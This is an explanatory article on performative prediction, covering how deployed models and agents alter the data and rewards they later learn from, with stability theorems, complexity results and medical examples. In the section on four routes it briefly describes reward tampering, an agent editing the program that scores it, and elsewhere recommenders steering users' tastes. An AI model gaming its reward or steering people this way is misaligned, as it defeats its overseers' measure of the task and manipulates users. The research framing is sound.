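# When deployed AI systems change the environment they learn from

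## What it means for a learning system to change its own environment

A deployed machine-learning system can change the data it later learns from. Take a site that shows videos. A model learns from past viewing records to predict how long each visitor would watch each video, and the site puts the videos with the longest predicted times at the top of the page. Visitors are more likely to click on videos there, so the promoted videos get more viewing than they would have further down. The site adds that viewing to its records, trains a new model on them and deploys it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of research on such loops, uses video recommendation as an example of a self-fulfilling prophecy.

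For example, suppose visitors would watch a video for 2 minutes on average if the site gave it no prominence, and each minute of predicted watch time leads the site to give the video enough prominence to add half a minute of actual watch time. The first model predicts 2 minutes, and visitors watch for 3. The next model, trained on that result, predicts 3 minutes, and visitors watch for 3.5. With further retraining, predicted and actual watch time both approach 4 minutes. An engineer who checked a late model against the log would find almost no error, even though about half of the recorded watch time comes from the prominence the video received because of the model's prediction.

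Retraining means fitting a new model to data collected while earlier models were in use, and then deploying the new one. The environment is everything outside the learner that produces its data, observations and rewards. Here it includes the visitors, the people who make the videos and the page itself. Most learning theory does not account for a loop between the learner and its environment. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write that the usual formulation of machine learning assumes an "immutable" source of data, one that no model's predictions can affect.

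### What the standard models hold fixed

In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, and the standard model of its situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states and a set of actions. Its transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, and its reward function r(s, a) gives the reward for doing so. The agent follows a policy π(a | s), a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its aim is a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, usually counting later rewards for somewhat less. The probability of a whole run of states and actions, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a trajectory, is a product:

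ρ(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

where ρ(s₀) is the probability of the starting state. The policy appears only in the factors marked π. If the agent switches to another policy, those factors change and the factors marked P stay as they were. This is the independence assumption in its first form: neither the transition function nor the reward function depends on which policy the agent follows. Textbooks seldom dwell on it. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) states it in a parenthesis, where the reward distribution is "determined by the environment and not affected by any policy".

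An agent in an MDP can change the state, but the rule by which states change and rewards arrive has to stay fixed. In chess, every move changes the board, and a chess program still fits the MDP, at least against an opponent who always plays by the same rule. On the video site, let the state be the last ten videos that a visitor watched. Recommending a cooking video may change that list, which the MDP allows. Now suppose the site has spent a year promoting misleading titles, and visitors have stopped trusting the top of the page. A visitor who has watched the same ten videos and is offered the same cooking video is less likely to watch it than a year ago. The assumption fails here because the site's own policy has changed how likely the visitor is to watch, even though the state and action are the same.

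*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) models an environment that depends on the deployed policy. Each policy π has its own Markov decision process, M(π) = (S, A, P_π, r_π, ρ). The states, actions and starting distribution are the same for every policy, but the transition and reward functions can differ. Besides recommenders, the paper uses the example of self-driving cars. Pedestrians and other drivers may behave differently once such cars are on the road, in which case the designers will have prepared the cars for traffic behavior that has since changed.

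Supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, has no states or actions, so the independence assumption takes a second form there. Training examples come independently from one fixed probability distribution D, and so do the examples that the model meets in use. The learner looks for the parameters θ with the smallest expected loss, E_{z∼D} ℓ(z; θ), where ℓ measures the model's error on an example z. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, replaced D with D(θ), the distribution that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. They call the function D(·) the distribution map. The independence assumption is then the special case in which D(θ) is the same for every θ, and retraining becomes the rule

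θₜ₊₁ = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θₜ)} ℓ(z; θ),

so that each model is the best fit to the data that its predecessor brought about.

Environments also change for reasons unrelated to the learner. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists user behaviour, network traffic and the weather among the things that may shift while an agent is in use. The two kinds of change can look identical in a data log, but they call for different reasoning. A change in the weather is the same whichever model is running, so comparing two models on last month's data is still fair. If the running model caused the change, choosing a model also means choosing the data, and last month's data show only how the other model would have done under conditions the running model created.

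The failure matters because guarantees, meaning proved statements about a system's behaviour, depend on assumptions that deployment can break. Suppose an engineer tests a finished classifier on 10,000 fresh examples from D, and it gets 2% of them wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate on D is within about 1.4 percentage points of 2%. Once the classifier is in use, however, its examples come from D(θ). The inequality is still true, but it doesn't limit the error rate on D(θ), which could be 2% or 40%, and the engineer couldn't tell which from the 10,000 test examples. Many of the safety claims that developers would like to make about AI systems similarly rely on a test or proof from before deployment and an assumption that deployment won't change the environment.

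### Four routes by which deployed systems break the assumption

The most familiar way a learning system changes its environment is through people's reactions to its predictions. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges the applicant a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts have the opposite effect and make themselves less accurate, because drivers crowd onto the road that the forecast showed as clear. In both cases the data distribution is no longer fixed, because the outcomes in next year's training data depend on this year's model.

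Recommenders may change users' tastes, which is a more lasting effect than getting them to click whatever is at the top of the page. After a year with one feed, someone may want different things than they did when they signed up. If the designers left tastes out of the state, the transition and reward functions depend on the policy, and the first form of the assumption fails.

Models also write text that later models train on. Web pages are a main source of training data for language models, and Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. This again violates the assumption that the data distribution is fixed, and it can happen even if no one reacts to a prediction.

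Finally, an agent can act on the source of its own reward. An agent with access to the program that computes its score may gain more reward by editing the program than by doing the task. Editing the program is a case of reward tampering, which means gaining reward by changing the reward process or its inputs instead of doing the task. The reward function is then no longer fixed, since the reward for a given piece of work depends on what the agent has done to the scoring.

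### Writing the influence into a larger state

An obvious reply is that designers can put the scoring program, the viewers' tastes and the text on the web into the state, because these are all facts about the world. An action that edits the scoring program then changes the state, as a chess move does, and the rule that connects states, actions and rewards is fixed again.

Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) spell out the construction for prediction problems in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, following earlier work by Brown and colleagues. The state is the current data distribution Q, and the action is the model θ that an institution deploys. A transition map Tr(θ, Q) gives the next distribution, and the reward depends on the deployed model's loss. Nothing the institution does alters Tr, so the independence assumption, which fails for Q, holds for Tr.

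The reply is mathematically correct. If the world runs on fixed laws, then some description of it, however long, has a fixed transition function. On this view, the independence assumption is partly a claim about the description the designers chose. Perdomo and colleagues acknowledge that any instance of their own framework can be treated as a reinforcement learning problem, or as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the reward of the one it chose. They add that such a general treatment loses the structure that made the problem tractable.

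The larger state makes it possible to define good long-run performance, which a series of separate fits cannot express. For instance, if the institution deploys the same model forever, the data settle to a limit under certain conditions, and the institution can then compare models by their loss in that limit instead of their loss next week. The larger state can also represent slow reactions. Traffic may settle into a new pattern within hours, while loan applicants may need years to learn how a bank's model responds to their payment habits. A distribution map that depends only on the latest model cannot represent people who are halfway through adapting.

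In the larger model, actions can also change viewers' tastes, so a learner that maximises reward has an incentive to shift those tastes towards whatever is easiest to satisfy. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering. They distinguish it from learning, which also lowers the loss, but does so by better fitting people as they currently are.

The reply seldom restores a guarantee for a deployed system. Besides a fixed transition function, theorems about learning in MDPs commonly require that the agent can observe the state and that it visits enough states, often enough, to learn the transitions between them.

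The video site can observe its users' clicks but not their tastes. When an agent gets only partial evidence about the state, the right model is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent has to act on the whole history of its observations, or on a probability distribution over the states it might be in. This is a much harder problem, though extra structure can make it easier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity* (2020) describes a method that treats the change in the environment as a hidden variable, infers its value from experience and passes that value to the policy. The method did substantially better than the leading alternatives of the time on a range of control tasks, but it depends on an assumption about how the hidden variable changes. Without that assumption, the problem is still a POMDP in the worst case.

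The number of states is another problem. If each of a million viewers has just ten yes-or-no tastes, the population has 2 to the power of 10,000,000 possible states. Learning bounds for finite MDPs typically get worse as the number of states grows, and at that size they are useless. The designers could treat each viewer as a separate MDP with 1,024 states, which may be a fair approximation on some sites. But this assumes that viewers do not influence one another and that video makers do not respond to what viewers in general have come to like.

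A deployed system can't reset its environment, whereas a program learning a video game can restart the game a million times. Nobody can restore the tastes viewers had last January or easily remove model-written text from the web, where Visokay and colleagues find that the share of pages containing it has risen by about 8 percentage points a year since the start of 2025. The system therefore has only one history to learn from, and that history grows slowly because each step in the larger model is one deployment. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, observe that a large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. The effective sample size for estimating Tr is closer to the few dozen.

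Sites can split their visitors and run two models side by side. This works well for quick reactions but less well for slow ones, because the two groups share friends and watch the same video makers, so each group lives partly in the environment that the other group's model produced. Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of no study that had recorded even a plain distribution map from real deployments. Such a record would cover only the models that someone had tried, and collecting it could be very expensive or even unethical. Experimenters instead use synthetic maps or add an invented reaction to a real but static dataset. The transition map is unlikely to be easier to measure, since it also has to track where the data were before.

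### The forerunners, and four views of what follows

Economists and sociologists studied this problem long before computer scientists did. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any forecast published with enough authority would set off economic activity that changed the outcome, and he concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could not make forecasting possible. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, described a sound bank that fails because its depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent. He contrasted the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit does not change in response to predictions. Merton also saw that such errors last because the prophet can cite the course of events as proof that he was right from the start, much as the engineer at the video site can cite the log.

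In the 1950s, Herbert Simon, who studied election forecasts, and Grunberg and Modigliani, who studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), answered Morgenstern mathematically. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's simplified version, R(ŷ) is the outcome that follows when a forecaster publishes the prediction ŷ, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. If R is continuous, its graph must meet the line y = ŷ somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true after publication. The 4 minutes in the video example is such a point. If R is not continuous, there may be no such point. For example, if every driver takes a road when the forecast congestion is below 0.5 and avoids it otherwise, actual congestion drops from high to low when the forecast reaches 0.5, and no forecast comes true.

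The argument proves that a self-consistent forecast exists, but it gives no practical method for finding one and leaves open whether one is desirable. Researchers hold roughly four views of this loop in machine learning. The first, which began with Perdomo and colleagues, is that repeated retraining converges on a model that stays the same when retrained on the data it helps produce, provided that its influence on the data is weak enough and the loss function is well behaved. The second is that convergence doesn't guarantee a good result. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that predictions can agree perfectly with the outcomes they help to cause and still explain none of the variation in them. The third view locates the danger in incentives, and asks designers to build systems that gain nothing from influencing people or the source of their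 reward, even when they have the power to do so. The fourth and most radical view rejects the separation of agent and environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that a real agent is part of the world and smaller than it, so the true world is never among the hypotheses the agent can consider, which "ruins a number of theoretical guarantees".

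## The view that repeated retraining settles down

When a deployed model becomes less accurate, developers usually retrain it on newer data. If people react to the new model as well, its accuracy may slip again, and developers often see the cycle as a nuisance. Perdomo and colleagues argued that the cycle can end by itself. They looked for a model that is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, because retraining such a model simply returns it. They called a model of this kind performatively stable:

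θ_PS = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θ_PS)} ℓ(z; θ).

The minimisation varies the model but keeps the data distribution fixed at D(θ_PS). A stable model therefore need not be performatively optimal, that is, have the lowest loss when each model is measured on the data it produces. In the video example, a prediction of 4 minutes is stable because visitors then watch for 4 minutes.

The distribution map D(·) can describe changes in who turns up as well as changes in what happens to them. However, Kehrenberg and colleagues note that it does not account for the effects of earlier models.

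### When influence is weak

Retraining can't be expected to settle if a tiny change in the model can produce a completely different population. Perdomo and colleagues therefore put a limit on how far the data can move. A distribution map has sensitivity L if, for any two models θ and θ′,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ L · ‖θ − θ′‖.

Here W is the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth, W is the smallest average distance the earth has to travel to turn one pile into the other.

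Their simulation of credit scoring shows one source of sensitivity. Applicants can alter some features, such as their number of open credit lines, at a cost that rises with the square of the change. An applicant who wants a better score does best to shift those features by L times the classifier's weights. The lower this cost, the larger L is.

The theorem also needs two properties of the loss. Strong convexity with constant γ means that the loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ in every direction, like a bowl without a flat bottom. Smoothness with constant K means that the slope of the loss changes by at most K for each unit of change in the model or in the data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that if

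ρ = L · K / γ < 1,

then retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point, and the remaining distance shrinks at least by the factor ρ in every round.

The proof compares two models, θ and θ′, that are a distance r apart and deployed in separate worlds. By the definition of sensitivity, the data in the two worlds are at most Lr apart, so at any given point the slopes of the average loss differ by at most KLr. A difference of that size can move the minimum of a loss with curvature γ by at most KLr/γ, so the next two models are at most ρr apart. If ρ is less than 1, retraining brings any two models closer together, which makes it a contraction. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that it has exactly one fixed point, the stable model, which retraining leaves unchanged. Taking θ′ to be the stable model shows that each round multiplies the distance between θ and the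 stable model by ρ or less.

In the video example, the outcome is 2 + θ/2, so L is ½. For squared error, K and γ are both 2, so ρ is also ½. The predictions were 2, 3 and 3.5 minutes, and their distances from 4 were 2, 1 and ½. At ρ = ½, it takes seven rounds to cut the distance by a factor of 100. At ρ = 0.99, it can take 459.

Perdomo and colleagues showed that convergence can fail if any one of the assumptions is dropped. The most surprising case is a loss without curvature. Let the loss be yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and let the outcome y be Lθ. If the deployed model is slightly above zero, so is the outcome, and the best fit to it is θ = −1. The outcome then turns negative, the best fit becomes θ = 1, and retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small the positive constant L is. In ordinary supervised learning, strong convexity mostly makes training faster, but here it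 can determine whether retraining converges.

The theorem also assumes that the developer sees the whole distribution in every round. Perdomo and colleagues gave a version for finite samples, but the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the number of features. Later work on stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model a little after each example, avoided that exponential growth but still required ρ < 1.

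### When the response jumps

Many institutions act on a prediction only when it crosses a cutoff. A school, for example, may give extra help to a student just below the cutoff but not to an almost identical student just above it. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites an analysis of Wisconsin's public schools in which the likelihood of graduating jumps at such a cutoff. If the map from models to data has a jump, it has no finite sensitivity, because two models can be arbitrarily close and still produce clearly different data.

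The simplest example of a problem with no stable model comes from the 2020 version of Perdomo and colleagues' paper. The model is a single number θ between 0 and 1, the loss is squared error, and the outcome is 0 if θ exceeds ½ and 1 otherwise. A stable model would have to equal the outcome it produces, so it could only be 0 or 1. But deploying 0 produces the outcome 1, and deploying 1 produces the outcome 0.

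The effect of retraining in this example depends on which data the developer uses. The table starts from θ = 0 and compares retraining on only the latest outcome with retraining on all outcomes so far, where the best fit is their average.

| Round | Model fitted to latest outcome | Its outcome | Model fitted to all past outcomes | Its outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
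| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 3/5 | 0 |

The developer who uses only the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The one who uses all the data returns to ½ in every odd round and gets closer to it in the even rounds, reaching 0.505 by round 100. But ½ is not a stable model, because it produces the outcome 1, and the best fit to that outcome is 1.

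Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by letting the developer choose among several models at random. A mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower loss on the data that the mixture produces. Not every mixture is stable. In an even mixture of the models 0 and 1, each model leads to the outcome it doesn't predict, so the average loss is 1. Half of the resulting outcomes are 0 and half are 1. The single model ½ would have a loss of ¼ on those data, which is ¾ lower than the mixture's loss.

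In an even mixture of 0.49 and 0.51, the first model produces the outcome 1 and the second produces 0, so both are off by 0.51 and the average loss is 0.2601. The best single model on these data is again ½, with a loss of 0.25, so the shortfall is about 0.01. Moving the two models closer to ½ makes the shortfall arbitrarily small, but it never reaches zero in this example. Farina and Perdomo prove in their paper on minimal deployments that this can happen even when the loss is convex and bounded.

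If the school mixes by using 0.49 for some students and 0.51 for others, chance decides which of two identical students gets help, a drawback that the loss doesn't measure. The calculation also assumes that each student reacts only to the model that scored them, which may not be true if students know one another.

### Finding a single stable model can be very hard

If the response is continuous, the loss is convex and the set of allowed parameters is closed and bounded, then a stable model exists no matter how strong the model's influence is. But Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding a stable model becomes PPAD-hard almost as soon as ρ exceeds 1.

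PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) defines it as the problems that one can translate efficiently into a problem called End-of-Line. End-of-Line involves a huge set of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. Given a point where a line starts, the task is to find another point where a line starts or ends. Such a point must exist, because the line from the given point can't go on forever or loop back to its start. But a short program can describe a network with 2^100 points, and following the arrows one by one could take longer than the age of the universe.

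A problem is PPAD-hard if an efficient algorithm for it could be used to solve every problem in PPAD efficiently. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Finding one in a general game is among the hardest problems in PPAD. Researchers know of no efficient algorithm for it, and cryptography gives a reason to doubt that one exists. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) cites a 2022 paper in which Bitansky and colleagues derive the hardness of PPAD from the assumed hardness of two problems used in cryptography, learning with errors and iterated squaring.

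The link to retraining is fairly direct. Anagnostides and colleagues use a squared-error loss and let the outcome be g(θ), for some function g that keeps the parameters within the allowed set. The best fit to the outcome g(θ) is g(θ) itself, so a model is stable exactly when θ = g(θ). Anyone who can find stable models can therefore find fixed points of g. Now take a hard fixed-point problem T and set

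g(θ) = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ).

This function has the same fixed points as T. Making λ small brings the function's sensitivity as close to 1 as desired, but requires finding the stable model more precisely.

The problem stays hard even if the response is a linear function plus a constant. Linear equations alone are easy to solve, but they can encode a game when each parameter must also stay between 0 and 1. For a model that is stable to within 0.001, the hardness result already applies at a ρ of about 1.07. Anagnostides and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that works for ρ slightly above 1, but the margin shrinks with the fourth power of the desired accuracy.

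One of their results holds without any assumption from complexity theory. In the worst case, any retraining method, however sophisticated, needs exponentially many fits to find a stable model if it learns about the environment by fitting models to data from earlier models.

These are worst-case results, and real borrowers may respond in much simpler ways than the players of a hard game. If the model has one parameter and the response is continuous, bisection finds a stable model quickly. A developer can also add a penalty on large parameters, which increases γ and lowers ρ. But the penalty changes the problem, and Anagnostides and colleagues warn that it may remove the equilibria worth finding.

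### Ordinary learning algorithms produce stable mixtures

Mixtures avoid both obstacles. Farina and Perdomo's main theorem concerns learning algorithms with no regret. A learner's external regret is the total loss of the models it used minus the total loss of the best single model on the same data. An algorithm has no regret if its external regret, divided by the number of rounds T, goes to zero as T grows for every possible sequence of data. Online gradient descent has this property when the loss is convex, and refitting to all past data has it when the loss is strongly convex.

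The theorem is that if a developer runs any such algorithm and then mixes all T models equally, the mixture is stable up to an error of regret/T. This holds for every distribution map, including those with jumps or arbitrarily strong influence.

The proof is short because no-regret guarantees already hold against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data. A population that reacts to the model is a special case of such an opponent, usually a less hostile one, so the guarantee covers the recorded data. The remaining step is to extend it to the distributions the data were drawn from. Each round's new example is a fresh draw from D(θₜ), so the difference between its loss and the expected loss is zero on average, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Over many rounds these differences largely cancel.

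For a strongly convex loss, the error is at most G²(log T + 1)/(2γT), where G is the steepest slope the loss can have. In the threshold example G and γ are both 2, so after 1,000 rounds the error is below 0.008. If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, the error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√T. The theorem also applies when several companies deploy models in the same market. Earlier results by Narang and colleagues required the square root of the sum of the companies' squared ρ values to be below 1. If each company has a ρ of 0.4, at most six companies can satisfy that condition. Farina and Perdomo only require each company to use a no-regret algorithm on its own data.

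The mixture settles here, but the models may keep changing, as they do in the threshold example, where the developer who uses all the data crosses the cutoff in every round.

A thousand rounds is also a lot for a company that deploys a new model a few dozen times a year. In their later paper, Farina and Perdomo reduced the number of deployments to about d log(1/ε), where d is the number of parameters and ε is the error the developer accepts. Their algorithm deploys a model, collects data and computes the average slope of the loss at that model. Because the loss is convex, no model on the uphill side could have done better on those data, so the algorithm discards that side and deploys a model from near the middle of what remains. Once the remaining region is small enough, no rival beats every deployed model by more than a small margin. Without further deployments, the algorithm then computes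 weights for the deployed models such that no rival beats the mixture by more than ε.

With d = 10 parameters and an error of ε = 0.001, d log(1/ε) is about 70 deployments, before constants and smaller factors, while a rate of 1/√T would require something like a million. Farina and Perdomo also prove that no algorithm can do much better than d log(1/ε) when the desired error is below roughly 1/d. A model with a billion parameters would therefore need far more deployments than is practical. A developer who accepts a rougher answer can go back to gradient descent, whose bound doesn't depend directly on d. If the maximum slope times the diameter of the parameter set is 1, the bound guarantees an error of 0.1 after 225 deployments.

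If ρ is at most 1, the developer can stop randomising and deploy the average of the models in the mixture. That average is a stable model because the algorithm's mixtures satisfy a slightly stricter condition than stability. This works even at ρ = 1, where plain retraining can fail.

Convexity is the assumption that matters most for modern systems. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its parameters, so these theorems don't cover it. Farina and Perdomo give a non-convex loss for which every mixture falls short by at least ¼. In their example, the outcome always equals the deployed model and the loss is lowest far from the outcome, so some other model always has a lower loss.

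### A signal that the model does not control

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, approaches strong influence differently. Instead of limiting how much the data can move, he assumes that part of every outcome doesn't depend on the model. On a video site, this part might reflect the quality of the video. Hardt calls it the stable signal and writes the average outcome for an item x as

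αf*(x) + βf(x),

where f* is the signal, f is the deployed model's prediction, α is the strength of the signal and β is the strength of the model's influence.

The next model follows from a basic fact about squared error. The prediction with the lowest average squared error for an item is the average outcome for that item. If the developer can fit any function of x, retraining therefore gives

fₜ₊₁ = αf* + βfₜ.

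A prediction that stays the same from one round to the next must satisfy f = αf* + βf, so the stable point is αf*/(1 − β). Subtracting this point from both sides of the recursion shows that each round multiplies the distance to it by β. In the video example, αf* was 2 minutes and β was ½, so the stable point is 2/(1 − ½) = 4 minutes.

Suppose that α is 0.1 and β is 0.9, so the model's influence has nine times the weight of the signal. The stable point is then 0.1f*/(1 − 0.9), which equals f*. If the first model predicts zero for every video, the gap to f* after t rounds is 0.9ᵗ times f*. It falls below 1% of f* after 44 rounds, which would take most of a year for a site that retrains weekly.

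Convergence here also follows from the 2020 theorem, because ρ is 0.9. Hardt's approach adds more when β is above 1. With α = 0.1 and β = 1.2, predictions that start at zero grow to almost 19 times f* after 20 rounds and keep growing. Errors in the first model grow just as fast, so their effect on the ranking never fades.

A penalty on large predictions fixes this. If the developer adds δf(x)² to the loss, the recursion becomes

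fₜ₊₁ = (αf* + βfₜ)/(1 + δ),

which converges for positive β whenever δ is greater than β − 1. With δ = 0.5, each round multiplies the distance by 0.8, and the predictions approach 0.1f*/(1.5 − 1.2) = f*/3. The ranking of the videos is right, because every prediction is the same fraction of its signal. The scale is wrong, and not only in comparison with f*. When the site deploys f*/3, visitors watch for 0.1f* + 1.2f*/3 = f*/2 on average, so the model permanently predicts a third less than what happens. This may be harmless on a page that only needs an ordering. It would matter to a bank that sets interest rates from predicted default risks.

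To choose the penalty, a developer needs some idea of how large β is. Hardt shows that the developer can calculate β from two rounds of retraining, by dividing the second change in the predictions by the first and multiplying by 1 + δ. In this example the ratio is 0.8, so β is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. The developer could then calculate the stable point of the unpenalised problem and deploy it right away. But with β = 1.2 the stable point is −f*/2, which ranks the videos from worst to best, so deploying it would be a bad idea.

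If only the ranking matters, the developer can instead rescale the predictions to the same overall size after every round. Hardt proves that the ranking then converges to the signal's ranking for any positive β, unless the first model is exactly opposed to the signal. He measures progress by the angle between the predictions and the signal, which is 0 degrees when they are proportional. With α = 0.1 and β = 1.2, his bound guarantees that an initial angle of 90 degrees falls below 1 degree within 60 rounds.

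### Whether there is such a signal, and whether it stays put

Some outcomes have no stable signal, as in the threshold example, where the model alone determines the outcome. If α is zero in Hardt's recursion, a sufficiently large penalty drives all predictions to zero, and rescaling preserves the first model's ranking forever. A very weak signal is only slightly better in practice. With α = 0.001 and β = 1.2, the angle takes about 5,700 rounds to fall from 90 degrees to 1 degree, which is more than a century of weekly retraining.

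Where a signal exists, it does not necessarily measure quality, because the signal is whatever affects outcomes independently of the model. If visitors spend longer watching videos with misleading titles, wherever the site places those videos, f* includes the effect of the titles, and the model will learn that effect through retraining.

The recursion also requires the site to keep collecting data on every video. Deployment may change how often visitors see each one, but if the site stops showing a low-ranked video altogether, it can't correct a prediction that was too low.

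A more common problem is probably that the model influences some items more than others. Hardt's analysis allows for this by giving each item its own β(x), so the stable point for an item with signal s(x) is s(x)/(1 − β(x)). Suppose a documentary has a signal of 1 and a β of 0.2, while a short clip has a signal of 0.8 and a β of 0.6 because people watch whatever plays next. The stable predictions are 1.25 for the documentary and 2 for the clip, so retraining converges but ranks the clip first, even though its signal is weaker. A penalty changes the denominators to 1 + δ − β(x), which brings their ratio closer to 1. A δ above 1.2 restores the right order here, but the developer would have to know both values of β to work that out.

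Deployment can also move the signal. If tastes shift immediately and in proportion to the predictions, the shift adds to β. Slow changes are harder to notice. Suppose each round moves the signal by 0.01 times the current prediction, while the signal also drifts 5% of the way back to where it started. The shift builds up until the drift balances it, which adds 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 to the model's influence. A site with a β of 0.9 then has a long-run influence of 1.1, and its predictions diverge unless it uses a penalty above 0.1. Yet the first two rounds of retraining would give an estimate of 0.9, which looks safe. Hardt notes that his two-round method no longer isolates β when the signal or the influence changes over time.

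If tastes never drift back, no penalty is large enough, because every positive prediction adds permanently to the signal. Rescaling still makes the ranking settle, but the result blends what visitors originally liked with what the first model happened to favour. A different first model would have led to a different ranking, and either ranking would look like a finding about the audience's tastes.

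Hardt proves a weaker result for signals that change. As long as the influence stays below 1 + δ by a fixed margin, two sites that start with different models but receive the same sequence of signals end up with the same predictions. Those predictions change with the signal, and they converge only if the signal and the influence do. The result doesn't apply if each site's models have changed its own visitors' tastes, because the sites then receive different signals.

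Farina and Perdomo's no-regret theorem applies even when the data depend on the whole history of deployed models. It guarantees that no single model would have had a much lower average loss on the recorded data. This holds whether visitors' tastes stayed the same or changed a lot, because the comparison takes the recorded tastes as given.

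## The view that a stable system can still do harm

A model can fit the data its use produces as well as any model could, while the people it is used on fare badly. Suppose a treatment raises patients' chance of survival from 20% to 60%, and a hospital withholds it from anyone whose predicted survival is below 30%. Assume all patients are alike, so the model gives a single predicted survival rate. If it predicts 20%, the doctors withhold the treatment and 20% of patients survive. If it predicts 60%, the doctors treat and 60% survive. Both predictions are exactly right, and both are performatively stable, because retraining on the resulting records returns the same number. Of every 1,000 patients, 800 die under the first prediction and 400 under the second.

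Retraining can settle on the worse of two stable outcomes. For example, if a hospital has treated everyone and 60% of patients survived, a model trained on its records predicts 60% survival, and the hospital goes on treating. If the hospital has treated no one and 20% survived, the model predicts 20% and the hospital goes on withholding treatment, so its records contain no treated patients whose survival could reveal the mistake.

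### Performative risk and what it rewards

On this second view, designers should judge a system by the outcomes it causes. Perdomo and colleagues gave a first measure, the performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)} ℓ(z; θ).

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. Unlike in the test for stability, each candidate comes with its own data.

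One might hope that the optimum is the prediction under which more patients live. With squared error it isn't. If a fraction p of patients survive and the model predicts θ, the expected squared error is

p(1 − p) + (p − θ)².

The first term measures how unpredictable survival is, and the second measures how wrong the model is. The second term is zero for both accurate predictions, which leaves an error of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the prediction of 20% and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the prediction of 60%. No other prediction has an error below 0.16, so the performatively optimal predictor is the one that predicts 20%, under which more patients die. Squared error would favour the treatment only if it raised survival above 80%, because only then would outcomes be more predictable with the treatment than without it.

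The loss therefore has to measure welfare. Suppose the hospital counts a loss of 1 for each death and 0 for each survivor. The performative risk is then 0.8 for the prediction of 20% and 0.4 for the prediction of 60%. But it's also 0.4 for a prediction of 99%, since every prediction from 30% up leads to treatment. To penalize inaccurate predictions, the hospital can add w times the squared error to the loss. The total is then 0.8 + 0.16w for 20% and 0.4 + 0.24w for 60%, so 60% is the only optimum as long as w is below 5. Someone has to choose w, and a real hospital would also have to decide how to weigh side effects, costs and months of life.

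An average loss can also hide differences in accuracy between groups. *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe, 2022) simulated a population split 80% to 20% between two groups. Retraining settled on a stable model that was right for about 89% of the majority and 54% of the minority. Giving more weight to the people with the highest losses raised accuracy for the minority to 66–67% but lowered it for the majority to 69–74%.

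Another theorem by Perdomo and colleagues supports retraining when a model has little influence on its data. If the loss is strongly convex with constant γ, changes by at most M per unit of change in the data, and the distribution map has sensitivity L, every stable model lies within 2ML/γ of every performative optimum. A stable model is therefore nearly optimal when L is small enough. However, the hospital's cutoff violates the sensitivity condition, and the theorem compares models by the loss the developer chose. If that loss is squared error, a nearly optimal model can still harm patients.

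### Accurate models that harm patients

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when accurate models can harm patients. In their main example, a medical centre wants to give fewer end-stage cancer patients radiotherapy because of its side effects. It trains a model to predict six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and gives radiotherapy only to patients with good predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get the therapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre now treats the wrong patients.

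An invented example shows why monitoring would miss this. Suppose half the patients have slow tumours and a 70% chance of survival with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast tumours and a 50% chance with radiotherapy or 30% without. A common measure of a model's performance is the AUC, the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting half. While everyone gets radiotherapy, the AUC is about 0.60. When the centre withdraws it from patients with fast tumours, the two groups' chances of survival move further apart, so the AUC rises to 0.70 and the model looks better.

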